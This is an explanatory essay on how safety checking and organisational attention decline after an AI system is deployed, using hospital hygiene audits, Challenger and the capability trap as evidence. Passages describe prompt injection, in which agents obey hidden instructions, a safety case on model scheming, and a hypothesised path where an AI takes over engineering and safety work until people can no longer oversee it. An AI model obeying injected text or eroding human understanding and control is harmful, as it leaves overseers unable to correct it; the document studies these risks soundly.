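# How safety practices and organisational attention erode after an AI system is deployed

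## What does it mean for safety practice to erode after deployment?

An organisation that uses an AI system normally has safety practices, which are things that staff or software do repeatedly to prevent or catch harm, such as reading outputs, answering alerts or re-running tests after an update. Deployment means putting the system to real use, whether the users are the public, paying customers or the developer's own employees. Safety practice erodes after deployment when people do this work less often or less carefully, or when the organisation gives it less time and money, without new evidence about the risk to justify the change. Much of the careful measurement of such declines comes from hospitals. Similar measurements are scarce for AI systems, and *The safety failures we are not instrumenting* (2026), a paper on overlooked hazards in AI, calls for researchers to measure how time pressure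 and managerial targets weaken human oversight outside the laboratory.

Suppose a company deploys a chatbot that answers questions about medicines. A filter flags any answer that might be unsafe, and the company requires a reviewer to read every flagged answer. In launch week, the team reads all 400 flagged answers, but a year later it reads one in ten.

Adherence, the share of occasions on which people carry out a required practice, has dropped from 100% to 10%. Staff commitment, the reviewers' willingness to do the job properly when it takes extra time, is harder to measure and may not have changed. If the chatbot now has ten times as many users, the filter flags 4,000 answers a week and the team still reads 400. The reviewers are working as hard as before, but the company has not hired more of them. In that case, the shortfall is in organisational attention, the people, money, management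 time and authority that an organisation gives to a safety matter. If the filter still flags 400 answers a week and the reviewers open only 40 because the rest always look fine, a loss of commitment is the more likely explanation.

Commitment can also fall while recorded adherence stays perfect, such as when a reviewer clicks "approve" on every flagged answer within two seconds. *Looks Fine to Me* (2026) studied how people oversee AI agents, which are systems that carry out multi-step tasks on their own. One participant described checking closely at first and then less carefully: "Once I know it is doing a good job, then I become mindless." Other participants noticed only later that they had been checking less.

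Organisational attention can also fade on its own, and measurement may decline first. *Assessing the COVID-19 legacy on hand hygiene* (2026) covers audits in three intensive care units. Auditors recorded 458 occasions for hand cleaning in the last quarter of 2021, 15 in the second quarter of 2023 and 325 in the third quarter of 2024. If the true rate of hand cleaning were 70%, the margin of error at 95% confidence would be about 4 percentage points for a random sample of 458 and 23 for a sample of 15. The 2023 sample was therefore too small to show whether adherence had changed. In hospital AI, *Managing a "responsibility vacuum" in AI monitoring and governance in healthcare* (Owens, Griffen and Damaraju, 2025) draws on interviews with 21 experts and finds that health systems define the work of monitoring poorly, do it inconsistently and undervalue it.

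### Changes that resemble erosion

The AI system itself may get worse while the people around it do exactly what they did before. *Artificial Intelligence in Healthcare Administration and Clinical Informatics* (2026) lists the usual causes of this "model drift": new patient populations, equipment, coding habits or workflows that no longer match the data used to build the model. *A framework for safe, ethical, and trustworthy AI deployment and integration* (2026) cites a COVID-19 diagnostic system whose accuracy score varied between 0.66 and 0.74 over 19 weeks of use, on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Safety practices can catch drift. Wang and Wang (2026), in *Hidden labor, monitoring, and exit burdens after hospital operational AI deployment*, describe an AI note-taking tool at UW Health, a hospital system in the United States. The accuracy of its diagnosis coding fell from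 79% to 35% after a template change. Staff who monitored the tool noticed the fall, which would otherwise have continued unseen, and they redesigned the template and retrained the tool's users.

A team may also check less because it has learned that the risk is low. This is good management if the evidence is real. When reviewers read *n* answers and find none harmful, the true rate of harmful answers could still be as high as roughly 3/*n* (the 95% upper bound given by the rule of three). After 400 clean answers, the rate could be as high as 0.75%, or 30 harmful answers in the next 4,000, and after 40 it could be as high as 7.5%. The sample must also come from the version of the system now in use. A year without reported problems is almost no evidence of low risk if few people were checking. Treating it as proof is close to what the sociologist Diane Vaughan named normalisation of deviance,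 in which departures from a safety standard come to count as normal because no disaster follows.

*Hand hygiene after the COVID-19 pandemic* (2025) reports that adherence at one hospital fell from 90.27% to 82.56%, while infections caught in the hospital rose significantly over the same period. The comparison cannot show that lower adherence caused the infections, but the rise makes it hard to defend the decline as a sensible response to lower risk as the virus receded.

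A more general objection to counting every departure from a protocol as decay comes from *The dynamic sustainability framework* (Chambers, Glasgow and Stange, 2013). The paper disputes two assumptions common among people who study health programmes. One is "voltage drop", the expectation that benefits shrink as a programme moves from trials into routine use. The other is "program drift", the expectation that any deviation from the manual makes the programme worse. The paper argues that programmes should change as their settings change. That is right, and it is why the definition of erosion needs its last condition. For example, reviewers who replace a useless check with a better one have not let safety practice erode.

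Lastly, an organisation may change its rule openly. If the chatbot company announces that reviewers will read only a random tenth of flagged answers, reviewers who read that tenth are following the new rule fully. The announcement isn't evidence about risk, and the company may have loosened the rule for bad reasons, but outsiders can see when the decision was made and challenge it. The question is then whether practice erodes under the new policy. *Assessing the sustainability of compliance with surgical site infection prophylaxis* (2022) is a plan for a study of this kind, on whether clinicians went back to their earlier habits after hospitals no longer had to report how well they followed rules on preventing surgical infections.

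### When the clock starts

For a hospital or company that buys an AI system, deployment begins on the day its own staff start using it, whatever testing the vendor did before. A large update counts partly as a new deployment. *Operationalizing AI-Enabled Cardiovascular Biomarkers* (2026) recommends that the buying institution keep responsibility for oversight, hold its own record of the version in use and reassess after version changes, new devices or shifts in the patient population. In practice, responsibility is often split between the buyer and the vendor. Radiologists in *How Do Radiologists Currently Monitor AI in Radiology* (2025) mostly wanted vendor and hospital to share it, and one objected to letting vendors "mark their own homework". Shared duties can lapse even when no one person has stopped doing anything. A dashboard doesn't help much by itself because, as Wang and Wang point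 out, it can flag a problem but cannot supply the staff time, vendor cooperation or authority to fix it.

Some buyers never start monitoring their AI systems. *A framework for safe, ethical, and trustworthy AI deployment and integration* cites a national sample of US hospitals in which 58.1% monitored their AI systems after implementation in 2024. The rest may have let monitoring lapse, which would be erosion, or may never have monitored at all. We cannot tell which from a single year's survey.

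Public launch can be the wrong starting point for measuring erosion at an AI laboratory, because its own staff may already have been using the model. Google DeepMind published a safety case for its model Gemini 2.5 Pro. A safety case is a structured argument, with evidence, that a system is safe enough to use in a given setting. DeepMind argued that the model lacked the ability to cause severe harm by covertly pursuing goals of its own, and stated that the case applied to "internal deployment". *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026) reports that the outside reviewers could not establish which teams would use the model, for what, or under what oversight, or whether the term included the rest of Google, which has roughly 185,000 employees. Without a list of users and uses, outsiders cannot count the occasions on which someone should have checked,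 so they cannot calculate adherence.

The same reviewers describe how internal use could cause damage later. Staff could come to over-rely on the current model and the organisation's defences could weaken, which a later, more capable model could then exploit. The reviewers were brainstorming possible hazards and did not observe this happening.

### The course of a decline

Two measurements a year apart don't show whether a practice is declining steadily toward zero or fell quickly and then levelled off. The chatbot team's adherence might have dropped a few points every month, or it might have fallen to one in ten by the second month and stayed there. A steady decline calls for early intervention, while a stable low level calls for a decision about whether that level is acceptable.

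In *Measuring persistence of implementation*, Bowman, Sobo and colleagues (2008) describe what can happen to performance once the extra support of a launch ends. It may slip and then hold above where it began, return to its starting level or below it, or follow a saw-tooth in which periodic "boosters" push it back up. Their own study shows how easily researchers can miss which of these is happening. They introduced computerised reminders and improvement groups for HIV care at 16 US veterans' facilities and followed the results for one further year. For hepatitis A screening, four of the five sites that had improved were still significantly above their baseline at the end, so the improvement could fairly be called sustained. But screening was still trending downward, and the researchers judged that they had probably stopped measuring before the low point. They concluded that it would have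 been better to measure monthly until the decline levelled off.

They also lost their comparison group, because the other sites were free to adopt the reminders. A related difficulty is separating the effects of time since a rollout from those of other events that year. A stepped-wedge trial helps with this because groups start the measure at different, usually randomised, times.

Comparison groups can also make a practice seem to erode when it hasn't. *Exploring long-term follow-up of effective implementation trials in schools* (2026) reports that a classroom exercise programme kept 61% of its effect six months after support ended. But activity in the programme schools barely changed, going from 148.5 minutes a week to 146.7, so the effect more likely shrank because the comparison schools caught up. A shrinking effect therefore doesn't prove that anyone has stopped doing the work, and the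 raw adherence figures need to be reported alongside it.

When people renew their effort after each incident, compliance data show spikes, but researchers can see them only if they have frequent readings and the dates of the incidents. For *Hand Hygiene Compliance Rate During the COVID-19 Pandemic*, Makhni, Umscheid and colleagues (2021) had frequent readings from an automated monitoring system at the University of Chicago Medical Center. According to Becker's Hospital Review's *Hand washing temporarily spiked during pandemic, Chicago hospital finds*, monthly hand hygiene adherence was 54.5% in September 2019 and peaked at 75.5% during the pandemic. CleanLink's *Hand Hygiene Falls Back To Pre-COVID Levels* gives a one-day high of 92.8% on 29 March 2020, and CMM's *Hospital Staff Handwashing Efforts Decline Despite the Pandemic* (2021) puts the rate four months later at 51.5%. The pattern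 also appears on a small scale among users of AI agents. A participant in *Looks Fine to Me* said that an invented citation "snapped me out of it" and led to more checking.

Some programmes last. *Sustainability of a well-established hand hygiene program* (2022) describes one at a North Carolina hospital where adherence rose between March and June 2020, when patient numbers were low. Adherence then fell from October to December, when COVID-19 admissions were high and the hospital had already begun to run short of staff. A claim of "no decline" therefore needs workload figures alongside adherence, because results look better in a quiet period than they would in a busy one. It also needs a count that does not depend on an observer. *Monitoring the Implementation of Tobacco Cessation Support Tools* (2023) took twelve months of data on alert completion in cancer clinics directly from the electronic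 health record. For AI review, the equivalent is the log of flagged and opened outputs. That log could be used to assess commitment only if it were combined with the time spent on each output and the share of known bad outputs that reviewers catch.

### Why launch week is a poor baseline

Launches attract extra support that tends to end with the launch period. Bowman and colleagues mention additional clinic staff, research assistants and endorsement from leaders. Measurements from that period therefore describe a practice under unusually good conditions. *Effectiveness of a multimodal hand hygiene campaign and obstacles to success* (2014) reports that adherence to hand hygiene rose sixfold after a six-week campaign in Addis Ababa, but cautions that this may have been an immediate surge that would wane. The choice of starting point also greatly affects the size of the decline in the Chicago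 figures, where adherence fell by 41 percentage points from the best day of March 2020 but by only 3 points from the previous September.

People also behave differently when they know that someone is watching, which researchers call the Hawthorne effect. In *Out of sight, out of mind*, Vaisman, Bannerman and colleagues (2020) measured how long this effect lasts. Between May 2018 and January 2019, electronic monitors on two hospital transplant wards counted 365,674 uses of the hand-cleaning dispensers, about 40% of the 911,791 that were called for. Human auditors openly visited random spots on the wards for an hour at a time. In the room nearest the auditor, staff used the dispensers 9.86 times an hour, against 3.98 otherwise. The rise was weaker farther away, and it did not last beyond the first hour after the auditor left.

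Purssell, Drey and colleagues (2020), in *The Hawthorne effect on adherence to hand hygiene in patient care*, report that hourly uses in that study went from 4.08 before the audit to 5.72 during it and 5.6 in the period just after, then fell to 4.06 and 3.9. These rises are much smaller than the one in the nearest room, perhaps because the figures cover more of the ward. Across the studies in their review, the effect ranged from 4.2% to 65.3%, with a median of 35.6%. They judged the studies' methods poor overall. Only two of the nine studies timed how long the effect lasted, and both found it brief.

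A newer study with a different design found a similar result. Rahe, Exner and Kruse (2026), in *Validity of hand antisepsis adherence observations*, fitted a German intensive care unit with dispensers that reported each use by Wi-Fi. They compared mornings when a trained student openly observed two rooms with mornings when nobody did. Adherence was 70% under observation and an estimated 53% or so without it, and dispenser use dropped back as soon as the student left. The unobserved estimate is based on a 24% reduction in dispenser use, but the hourly rates in the paper (3.9 and 2.6 uses per patient) imply a reduction of a third, which would put unobserved adherence nearer 47%. The gap is large either way, though it comes from one unit over six weeks. Observed adherence also depended on who was watching, as a well-known hygiene specialist had for years recorded 80 to 85% in the same unit.

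Staff can easily tell when they are being audited. In Livorsi, Goedken and colleagues' *Evaluation of Barriers to Audit-and-Feedback Programs That Used Direct Observation* (2018), an infection specialist recalled nurses telling each other, "Oh, they're out there observing. Wash your hands." Wu, Lee and colleagues' *Identifying heterogeneity in the Hawthorne effect on hand hygiene observation* (2018) matched 3,047 pairs of open and covert observations and found adherence of 78% under open observation and 55% under covert observation. The gap was 30 points among nurses and 11 among physicians, so a single correction factor would not fit both groups. Even covert observation may affect behaviour if it goes on too long. *Effect of Frequency of Changing Point-of-Use Reminder Signs* (2019) limited sessions to 15 minutes because earlier work suggested that adherence starts to rise after about that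 long.

The chatbot team's 100% in launch week probably reflects some of both effects, since managers watch most closely when a product is new. The review logs from after the extra launch staff have left would give a fairer baseline. None of these studies measured people reviewing AI outputs, and reviewers whose software records every click might keep behaving as if an auditor were present. The Chicago hospital gives some reason to doubt this, because its automated system was also recording staff in September 2019, when they cleaned their hands on 54.5% of occasions.

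## Why would attention fall when nothing has gone wrong?

People who work near a hazard for years without an accident tend to conclude that the hazard is small. They may be right, but the lack of accidents can also come from luck or from the checks that people are now tempted to drop, and their experience would feel the same in each case.

The best-known study of how this happens is Diane Vaughan's work on the space shuttle *Challenger*, from which she drew the term normalisation of deviance. O-rings sealed the joints in the shuttle's booster rockets, and the design goal was for no joint ever to fail. *Rasmussen and practical drift*, a teaching page on industrial safety, reports that the rings were damaged on 14 of the 24 flights before the accident. Engineers tracked the damage openly. As shuttles kept returning safely, people at NASA began to feel that the damage was not dangerous, and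 managers approved formal waivers so that launches could continue.

The change happened one flight at a time. The first damaged ring was a surprise and a departure from the design. Once a shuttle had landed safely with a damaged ring, the next one was something people had seen before. After several more, people expected damage and no longer thought of it as a departure, although it far exceeded what NASA's own safety rules allowed.

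*The Normalization of Deviance in AI Development* (Barkett, Graham and colleagues, 2026) also describes the effect of a launch schedule that had already slipped several times. Engineers once had to show that a flight was safe, but by the end anyone who wanted to stop a flight had to show that it was unsafe. On the night of 27 January 1986, engineers at Morton Thiokol, which made the boosters, argued in a teleconference that the O-rings could fail in the freezing weather forecast for the morning, but they lost the argument. *Challenger* broke apart 73 seconds into its flight, and all seven astronauts died.

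In Vaughan's account, the managers believed that the launch was safe, and a long record seemed to support them. They were not knowingly risking lives to keep to a schedule. They also followed procedure, since the waivers were official. Someone checking their compliance might have found nothing wrong, because the standard had changed.

NASA had lost no shuttles, but more than half of the flights had produced a warning. The agency later repeated the pattern with foam that broke off the shuttle's fuel tank. Staff treated the foam as a maintenance matter until a piece fatally damaged *Columbia* in 2003.

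### How much a clean record proves

Suppose an incident has the same chance *p* of happening in any week, regardless of what happened in earlier weeks. The chance of *n* weeks in a row without an incident is then (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The highest rate still reasonably compatible with such a run is the value of *p* that makes this chance 5%, which is 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*). This is close to 3/*n* because the natural logarithm of 20 is almost exactly 3. The approximation is called the rule of three, and it gave the upper bounds for the chatbot's flagged answers.

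After 100 weeks without an incident, the weekly risk could therefore still be about 3%. At that rate, the chance of at least one incident in the next 52 weeks is 1 − 0.97⁵², or roughly 79%. That is the pessimistic end of the range, and the true risk could be close to zero. Someone who initially thought every rate equally likely would now put the chance of an incident in those 52 weeks at about one in three. By the formula that gave the 3% figure, 24 shuttle flights without a loss were compatible with a risk of nearly 12% per flight.

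The calculation also assumes that someone would have noticed any incident. If staff notice only half of incidents, the upper bound after 100 apparently clean weeks doubles to 6% a week, and the chance of at least one within a year at that rate rises to about 96%. Another assumption is that all the clean weeks came from the version of the system now in use.

Attackers break the assumption of independence because they choose when to strike. An attacker may wait until an agent has access to something worth stealing, so a hundred weeks without an attack are weak evidence that the agent will be safe once it has that access. In December 2025, Johann Rehberger published an essay that applied Vaughan's idea to prompt injection, an attack in which someone hides instructions in a web page or email and an agent reads and obeys them. Willison (2025), in *The Normalization of Deviance in AI*, quotes his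 argument that companies increasingly let agents act on untrusted text and then relax or skip human oversight because "it worked last time." Rehberger objects that they mistake the absence of a successful attack for security. He argues by example and does not count how many companies have relaxed their oversight.

### When less checking is reasonable

A clean record can justify less checking if it is long enough for the stakes. In *Counting the Bandages*, a preprint, independent researcher Lijo (2026) calculates how long that is for someone who checks drafts written by an AI system. In the paper's example, finding an error that is present takes 5 minutes on average, repairing it takes 10, and an error that slips through takes up 600 minutes of somebody's time later. Checking stops being worthwhile once the share of drafts with an error falls below 5 ÷ (600 − 10), or about 0.85%. The organisation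 needs 352 consecutive error-free audited drafts, all from the same kind of task, to show with 95% confidence that the share is below that level. If a missed error took up ten times as much time, the organisation would need nearly 3,600.

To justify removing a safeguard, a year without incidents must also show how the system behaves without it. If reviewers read every flagged answer that year and found none harmful, they have learned something about the chatbot itself. But if they blocked four harmful answers a week and no user came to harm, they have learned only that the chatbot is safe with reviewers in place, which is no reason to remove them. Both years would look free of incidents to someone who didn't know what the reviewers had blocked.

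Cutting checks can make the safety record look better. Suppose a chatbot produces 400 flagged answers a week, and one in a hundred is harmful. A team that reads all 400 will find about four harmful answers a week, and will almost never find none. A team that reads only 40 will find none in about two weeks out of three. A manager who watches only the number of harmful answers found will see a sharp improvement just after the cut, even though the chatbot has not changed.

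Trusting a system too much can waste more time than trusting it too little. Lijo compares a checker who knows the true error rate with one who believes it is ten times lower. With the example's figures, and an AI system that errs often enough for both to do some checking, the over-trusting checker saves about 12 minutes per draft but loses 33.5 minutes overall once the extra errors are counted. A checker who believes the error rate is ten times higher than it is loses about 7 minutes. The over-trusting checker benefits from the saved time immediately, while the loss often falls on someone else.

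Lijo also ran a small experiment in which one AI model reviewed briefs drafted by another. When the reviewer was given an error rate ten times lower than the real one, it checked seven fewer of the nine figures in each brief than when it was given the true rate. It let a wrong figure through in 22.5% of briefs, compared with none when it had the true rate. This fits the theoretical model, but the reviewer was software working from explicit costs, so the result is not evidence about how people behave.

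### Why people miss what they rarely see

Rare errors are also harder to catch, even for someone who is still trying. Psychologists who study visual search, such as looking for weapons in X-rays of luggage, call this the low-prevalence effect. People miss a larger share of targets when few images contain one than when many do. After a long run of images without a target, they tend to stop searching each new one sooner and to want stronger evidence before reporting a target.

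This makes the clean record even weaker evidence of safety, because reviewers get worse at noticing harm as the record grows. Suppose that reviewers catch nine in ten harmful answers at launch, when such answers are common, and six in ten once they are rare. After 100 clean weeks, the upper bound is about 3.3% a week if reviewers still catch nine in ten, but 5% if they catch six in ten. A team that tested its reviewers only at launch would use 3.3%, which is too low. The size of the effect in luggage screening may not carry over to reviewers of text, because reading a paragraph is a different task from scanning an X-ray.

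Some of the rise in the share of errors missed would occur even with a perfectly sensible reviewer. In Lijo's model, the best amount of checking falls as the AI system improves. With the same example figures, such a reviewer misses about 8% of the errors when one draft in ten has one, and about 42% when one draft in fifty does. The share of all drafts that go out with an error stays at 0.85% in both cases. A reviewer who catches a smaller share of errors than a year ago may therefore not have become careless. This reasoning holds only if the reviewer knows the current error rate and gives full weight to costs that fall on other people, and the model assumes both.

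### The pull of cost and workload

Checking can decline even when nobody is short of money or time, but in most organisations people are short of both. Rasmussen (1997), in *Risk management in a dynamic society*, described work as movement inside a space with three edges. Past one edge, the organisation produces too little and fails financially. Past another, the workload is more than people and equipment can bear. Past the third, accidents happen.

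People can tell when they are near the first two edges. Managers move away from financial failure by asking for more output at lower cost, and staff move away from overload by finding easier ways to do the job. Both responses tend to move the work towards the accident edge. According to *Rasmussen and practical drift*, accidents are so rare that operators have little evidence of where that edge lies, and it can shift when the organisation or its technology changes.

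At the chatbot company, a reviewer might notice that flagged answers about vitamins are nearly always harmless and start skipping them. A manager might then move one of the five reviewers to a new product, since the team seems to be coping. The remaining four might agree to skim long answers on Fridays. Each change saves time and no harm follows, so it becomes normal and the next change builds on it. The organisational theorist Scott Snook, who studied how American fighter pilots shot down two friendly helicopters over Iraq in 1994, wrote that such habits become "legitimized through unremarkable repetition".

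Other safety researchers dispute how much this explains. Sidney Dekker points out that departures from procedure may be just as common before safe outcomes as before accidents. After a disaster, investigators look for departures and treat the ones they find as causes, although the same departures may have been routine for years. Erik Hollnagel argues that people who vary their work are normally learning to handle uncertainty, and that most drift is therefore towards success.

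These objections limit what anyone can conclude from a list of skipped steps. To show that departures raise the risk, researchers would need to count them in comparable organisations that had no accident, and accident investigators rarely do. The objections are less damaging to Rasmussen's account of pressure, which concerns why practice changes and in which direction. A reviewer under time pressure has an obvious reason to drop a slow check and little reason to add one.

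### Why prevention earns no credit

Cutting prevention is also tempting because results usually improve at first. *Nobody Ever Gets Credit for Fixing Problems that Never Happened* (Repenning and Sterman, 2001) draws on more than a dozen case studies of companies in industries such as chemicals, telecommunications and car making. Its title comes from an engineer at a car company.

In their model, an organisation's output depends on how many hours people work and on its capability, meaning how much good work each hour yields. Capability builds slowly through maintenance, training and the repair of underlying faults, and it decays if people neglect them. When output falls short of a target, staff can work longer hours, but only up to a point. After that, they take time from maintenance and training.

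Output then rises, because people have more hours for production and the machines have not yet begun to wear out. Repenning and Sterman call this the "grace period". Later, capability declines and output falls below where it began. Managers respond by pressing for more production, which takes still more time from maintenance. Repenning and Sterman call this cycle the capability trap. To escape it, an organisation must restore maintenance, which means stopping machines that still work to service them and producing less for a while.

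Managers learn the wrong lesson from this. In one of the paper's examples, a company needs six more productive hours a week from each employee. Employees find two of these hours by taking fewer breaks and the other four by skipping training and improvement work. Managers see six hours' worth of extra output and attribute it all to harder work, so they overestimate the effect of their pressure by a factor of three. When capability drops months later, they are more likely to blame lazy staff than a decision they have forgotten. Employees make this misjudgement worse by hiding the shortcuts.

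Promotion also draws attention away from prevention. Companies reward people who rescue failing projects over those who prevent failures, because everyone can see a rescue, whereas a prevented failure looks like an uneventful month. The rescuers then rise to senior posts and favor people like themselves.

An internal study at the chemical company Du Pont found in 1991 that it spent 10 to 30% more on maintenance, relative to the value of its plants, than the best companies in its industry, yet its plants were running 10 to 15% less of the time. Repenning and Sterman trace this kind of result to budget cuts. A plant has to repair broken equipment, so the cuts fall on planned maintenance. More equipment then breaks, and mechanics leave planned work to repair it. Du Pont later ran a programme that trained staff to put planned maintenance first. Direct maintenance costs fell by an average of 20%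 at the plants that had adopted the programme by the end of 1993 and rose by 7% at 23 comparable plants that had not.

A member of the Du Pont team predicted that the company would take people off the work once the problems receded, and that the problems would then return. Staff cuts did follow, and they limited the programme's expansion. But the cuts were part of a company-wide drive to save money, so they do not show that success itself caused the loss of attention. Du Pont also did not assign plants to the programme at random, and the plants that adopted it may have been better managed to begin with.

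In some respects, the theory fits safety work better than it fits manufacturing. Neglected pumps break within months or years, and the plant that neglected them pays for the repairs. A chatbot company that stops reading flagged answers may go much longer before a serious case occurs, and a user may bear most of the harm. The grace period could outlast the career of the manager who made the cut. *The Capability Trap*, a conference abstract that builds on Repenning and Sterman's work, suggests that the same process led to the fatal collapse of the I-35 bridge in Minneapolis. But such failures are rare, so researchers have few chances to test the theory.

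### Losing the reasons behind a rule

Many safety rules begin as a response to one event. For example, after an operator misses a high reading, the company might tell operators to check that reading on every shift. *Rasmussen and practical drift* describes how procedures become long and complex as such checks accumulate, and notes that the problem is worse when nobody tells frontline staff why a check exists.

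The people who saw the event can explain the rule to anyone who complains about it, as long as they are still there. If a fifth of the staff leaves each year, and those who saw the event are as likely to leave as anyone else, about a third of them will remain after five years and a tenth after ten. Their replacements see a ten-minute task that, in their experience, has never found anything. Nobody has told them of the danger, so they don't know they are taking a risk when they skip it.

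Repenning and Sterman also say that improvements don't last as long in organisations where products or people change quickly. Documentation could preserve the reasons for an improvement, but writing it is the kind of work people drop under pressure. An engineering manager told them that engineers had finished projects faster by not recording what they had done, which left later teams unable to reuse the work.

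A practice can survive turnover. BP announced in 1996 that it would close its refinery in Lima, Ohio, and some employees left. According to Winston Ledet, who had led the Du Pont programme and then worked with the refinery, those who stayed made it their first priority to avoid returning to constant emergency repairs as experienced colleagues left. Pump failures fell from more than 640 in 1991 to 131 in 1998, and another company bought the refinery and kept it open. The remaining staff had an unusually strong motive because their jobs depended on the result.

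Some old rules are also no longer needed. A check may guard against a fault in equipment that the company has since replaced. Without a record of why it was introduced, new staff cannot tell it apart from a check that still matters, and they may keep the useless one and drop the other.

### Are AI developers drifting in the same way?

Barkett and colleagues argue that the companies building the most advanced AI systems now have the same conditions that were behind *Challenger*, the 1979 reactor accident at Three Mile Island, and the crashes of two Boeing 737 MAX aircraft in 2018 and 2019. They identify four mechanisms in these cases and look for each in AI development.

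The first is production pressure. AI companies compete with one another, and governments treat AI as a contest between the United States and China. A safety test that might delay a release therefore looks like an obstacle, and Barkett and colleagues claim that the burden of proof has already reversed, as it did at NASA. The pressure is plausible, but their evidence for the reversal is weak. They cite a 2016 mathematical model of an AI race, a 2014 book, a 2018 paper on the rhetoric of an AI race and a 2025 paper on cooperation between laboratories. Three of the four appeared before ChatGPT, so they cannot describe how laboratories decide on releases now.

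The 3/*n* calculation exposes the false assurance that comes from success. When a model passes its tests and causes no visible harm in use, the developer takes this as support for both the model and the tests. The next model is also more capable, so the earlier model's record may not apply to it, yet that record makes stricter tests harder to argue for. Barkett and colleagues would have developers treat past releases as precedent rather than proof, and would require fresh evidence of safety before each new stage of a release.

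Vaughan used the term "structural secrecy" for the way the ordinary division of work can keep information from the people who need it, without anyone hiding it. Operators at Three Mile Island had grown used to handling small faults informally and did not report them systematically, so nobody with the authority to act saw the pattern. In AI companies, safety researchers, product teams and executives have different information and incentives, and a team that finds a dangerous flaw may have no power to stop a launch. The main evidence for this is public testimony from safety researchers who resigned and said their employers had put products first. Their accounts are first-hand, but people who resign in protest are not a representative sample of staff.

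The last mechanism is the weakening of independent oversight. Boeing employees did much of the safety analysis for which the US aviation regulator was nominally responsible, and the regulator's managers overruled its engineers when they objected. AI developers likewise write, apply and enforce most of the safety policies that bind them, and much of the expertise needed to judge their systems is inside those companies. Barkett and colleagues call this mechanism perhaps the most advanced of the four, but they also describe AI governance as "embryonic". If independent oversight has never been strong, its weakness is a serious problem but not an example of erosion.

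Barkett and colleagues acknowledge that "consistency is not proof", because the resignations and rewritten safety policies would look much the same if companies were learning and adapting under difficult conditions. They propose distinguishing the two explanations by checking whether policy changes follow new safety findings or competitors' moves. They also accept that AI developers know far more about these dangers than NASA or Boeing did at a similar stage, but they doubt that awareness is enough while the incentives stay the same.

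Another difficulty is that all three of Barkett and colleagues' cases are disasters. They chose them because investigators had documented them unusually well, and they say the cases show how the mechanisms work, not how often they end in failure. Many organisations face tight schedules and rely on past success without ever having a disaster. Barkett and colleagues also cite a review of 33 studies that found these mechanisms in every industry it covered, from rail to health care. But the review collected studies that applied the idea of normalised deviance, so it cannot show how common the process is or how much the process raises the chance of an accident.

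### When the AI system takes over the safety work

NASA engineers could still inspect an O-ring after they had stopped worrying about what they saw. An organisation that hands its safety work to an AI system may also lose the ability to make such inspections. *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* describes how this could happen.

A team first gives the system small, low-risk tasks, such as writing documentation or testing pieces of code. The system does them well, so the team gives it more freedom and checks the results less closely. It then takes on work that senior engineers used to do, with less and less supervision. Eventually it writes most of the new software or, in a research team, runs much of the development of the next AI system. At each stage, the team checks less because the system has a real record of good work.

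People can control a system only if they understand what it is doing and can step in when it goes wrong. Engineers who no longer write or read most of the code gradually lose that understanding and may not recognise a fault. The safety measures may also stop fitting software that nobody fully understands. According to the reviewers, this requires only that the AI system can act on its own, not that it has harmful aims, and developers are deliberately building that ability because customers want it.

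Repenning and Sterman's model suggests why an organisation might be slow to notice that its people are losing their understanding of the work. Human understanding is a form of capability, and it decays when people stop using it. In a factory, this decay eventually reduces output, so managers can see that something is wrong. Here the AI system keeps output high, so managers may never see that drop. If the system also writes the tests, a long run of passes no longer shows that people looked for faults and found none.

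The reviewers judged this path "highly plausible" where a company lacks strong oversight, based on how organisations have drifted in other industries. They expected the severity to vary with the team and the work it hands over. Recovery would take longer than at the chatbot company, which could tell its own reviewers to go back to reading all 400 flagged answers the next week. Engineers who had lost track of a large body of code would have to relearn it before they could check it well.

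## What happened when other institutions tracked safety measures for years?

Time pressure and a long run without accidents both give people reasons to check less, but it takes measurements over several years to learn how often checking declines and how fast. Much of the best evidence comes from hospitals. Some safety measures faded within months of launch, while others held for three years, usually where someone kept tracking them.

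### How a staggered start reveals a decline

Suppose the chatbot company has three review teams, and each opens half of its flagged answers. The company adds a reminder that appears whenever a flagged answer has gone unread for a day. Team A gets the reminder in month 2, Team B in month 3 and Team C in month 4. The reminder raises adherence by 20 points in a team's first month with it and by 5 points in every later month. In month 3, a news story about dangerous advice from another company's chatbot makes reviewers more careful and raises every team's adherence by 10 points for that month.

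| | Month 1 | Month 2 | Month 3 | Month 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Team A (reminder from month 2) | 50% | 70% | 65% | 55% |
| Team B (reminder from month 3) | 50% | 50% | 80% | 55% |
| Team C (reminder from month 4) | 50% | 50% | 60% | 70% |

The reminder lost three quarters of its effect after one month. Because of the news story, most of that loss doesn't show in Team A's figures of 70%, 65% and 55%, and someone who looked only at those would probably conclude that the reminder wears off gradually.

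Comparing the teams in month 3 separates the effect of the reminder from the effect of the news. Team C has no reminder yet, so its 60% shows how careful reviewers were that month without one. Team B, in its first month with the reminder, is 20 points higher, and Team A, in its second month, is 5 points higher. If all three teams had started in month 2, the company could not have told the two effects apart. In a stepped-wedge trial, researchers usually draw the starting order at random so that the keenest team doesn't go first by default.

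In *Analysis of stepped wedge cluster randomized trials*, Kenny, Voldal and colleagues (2021) distinguish "exposure time", the time since a group started a measure, from "study time", the time since the whole study began. They examine the errors that result when analysts ignore exposure time and report one average effect.

In the example, the teams had the reminder for six team-months in total. The gain was 20 points in three of those and 5 points in the other three, so the average was 12.5 points. No team gained 12.5 points in any month, and a manager planning for next year should expect a gain of 5.

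The usual statistical model can mislead even more. It produces a single estimate of a measure's effect and assumes that the effect is immediate and constant. Kenny and colleagues prove that when the effect changes over time, this estimate is a weighted sum of the effects at each exposure time. The weights add up to one, but they are not equal and some can be negative.

For three teams with no lasting differences between them, the weights are 0.75 for the first month of exposure, 0.25 for the second and 0 for the third, so the estimate is 0.75 × 20 + 0.25 × 5, or 16.25 points. If lasting differences between teams instead make up half of the random variation in their monthly figures, a share that Kenny and colleagues consider reasonable, the weights become about 1.07, 0.14 and −0.21. The estimate then rises to 21 points, more than any team gained in any month.

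This happens because the calculation compares a team that is just getting the reminder with teams that already have it. In month 4, Team B's gain drops from 20 points to 5. Since the calculation treats gains as constant, it attributes part of the drop to a bad month for everyone. Team C did well in that supposedly bad month, so the calculation overstates its gain.

The same weights understate the effect of a measure that takes time to work. A reminder that did nothing for two months and then raised adherence by 20 points would get an estimate of about −4, as if it had done harm. Anyone who chose between safety measures using these estimates would tend to favour the ones whose effects fade.

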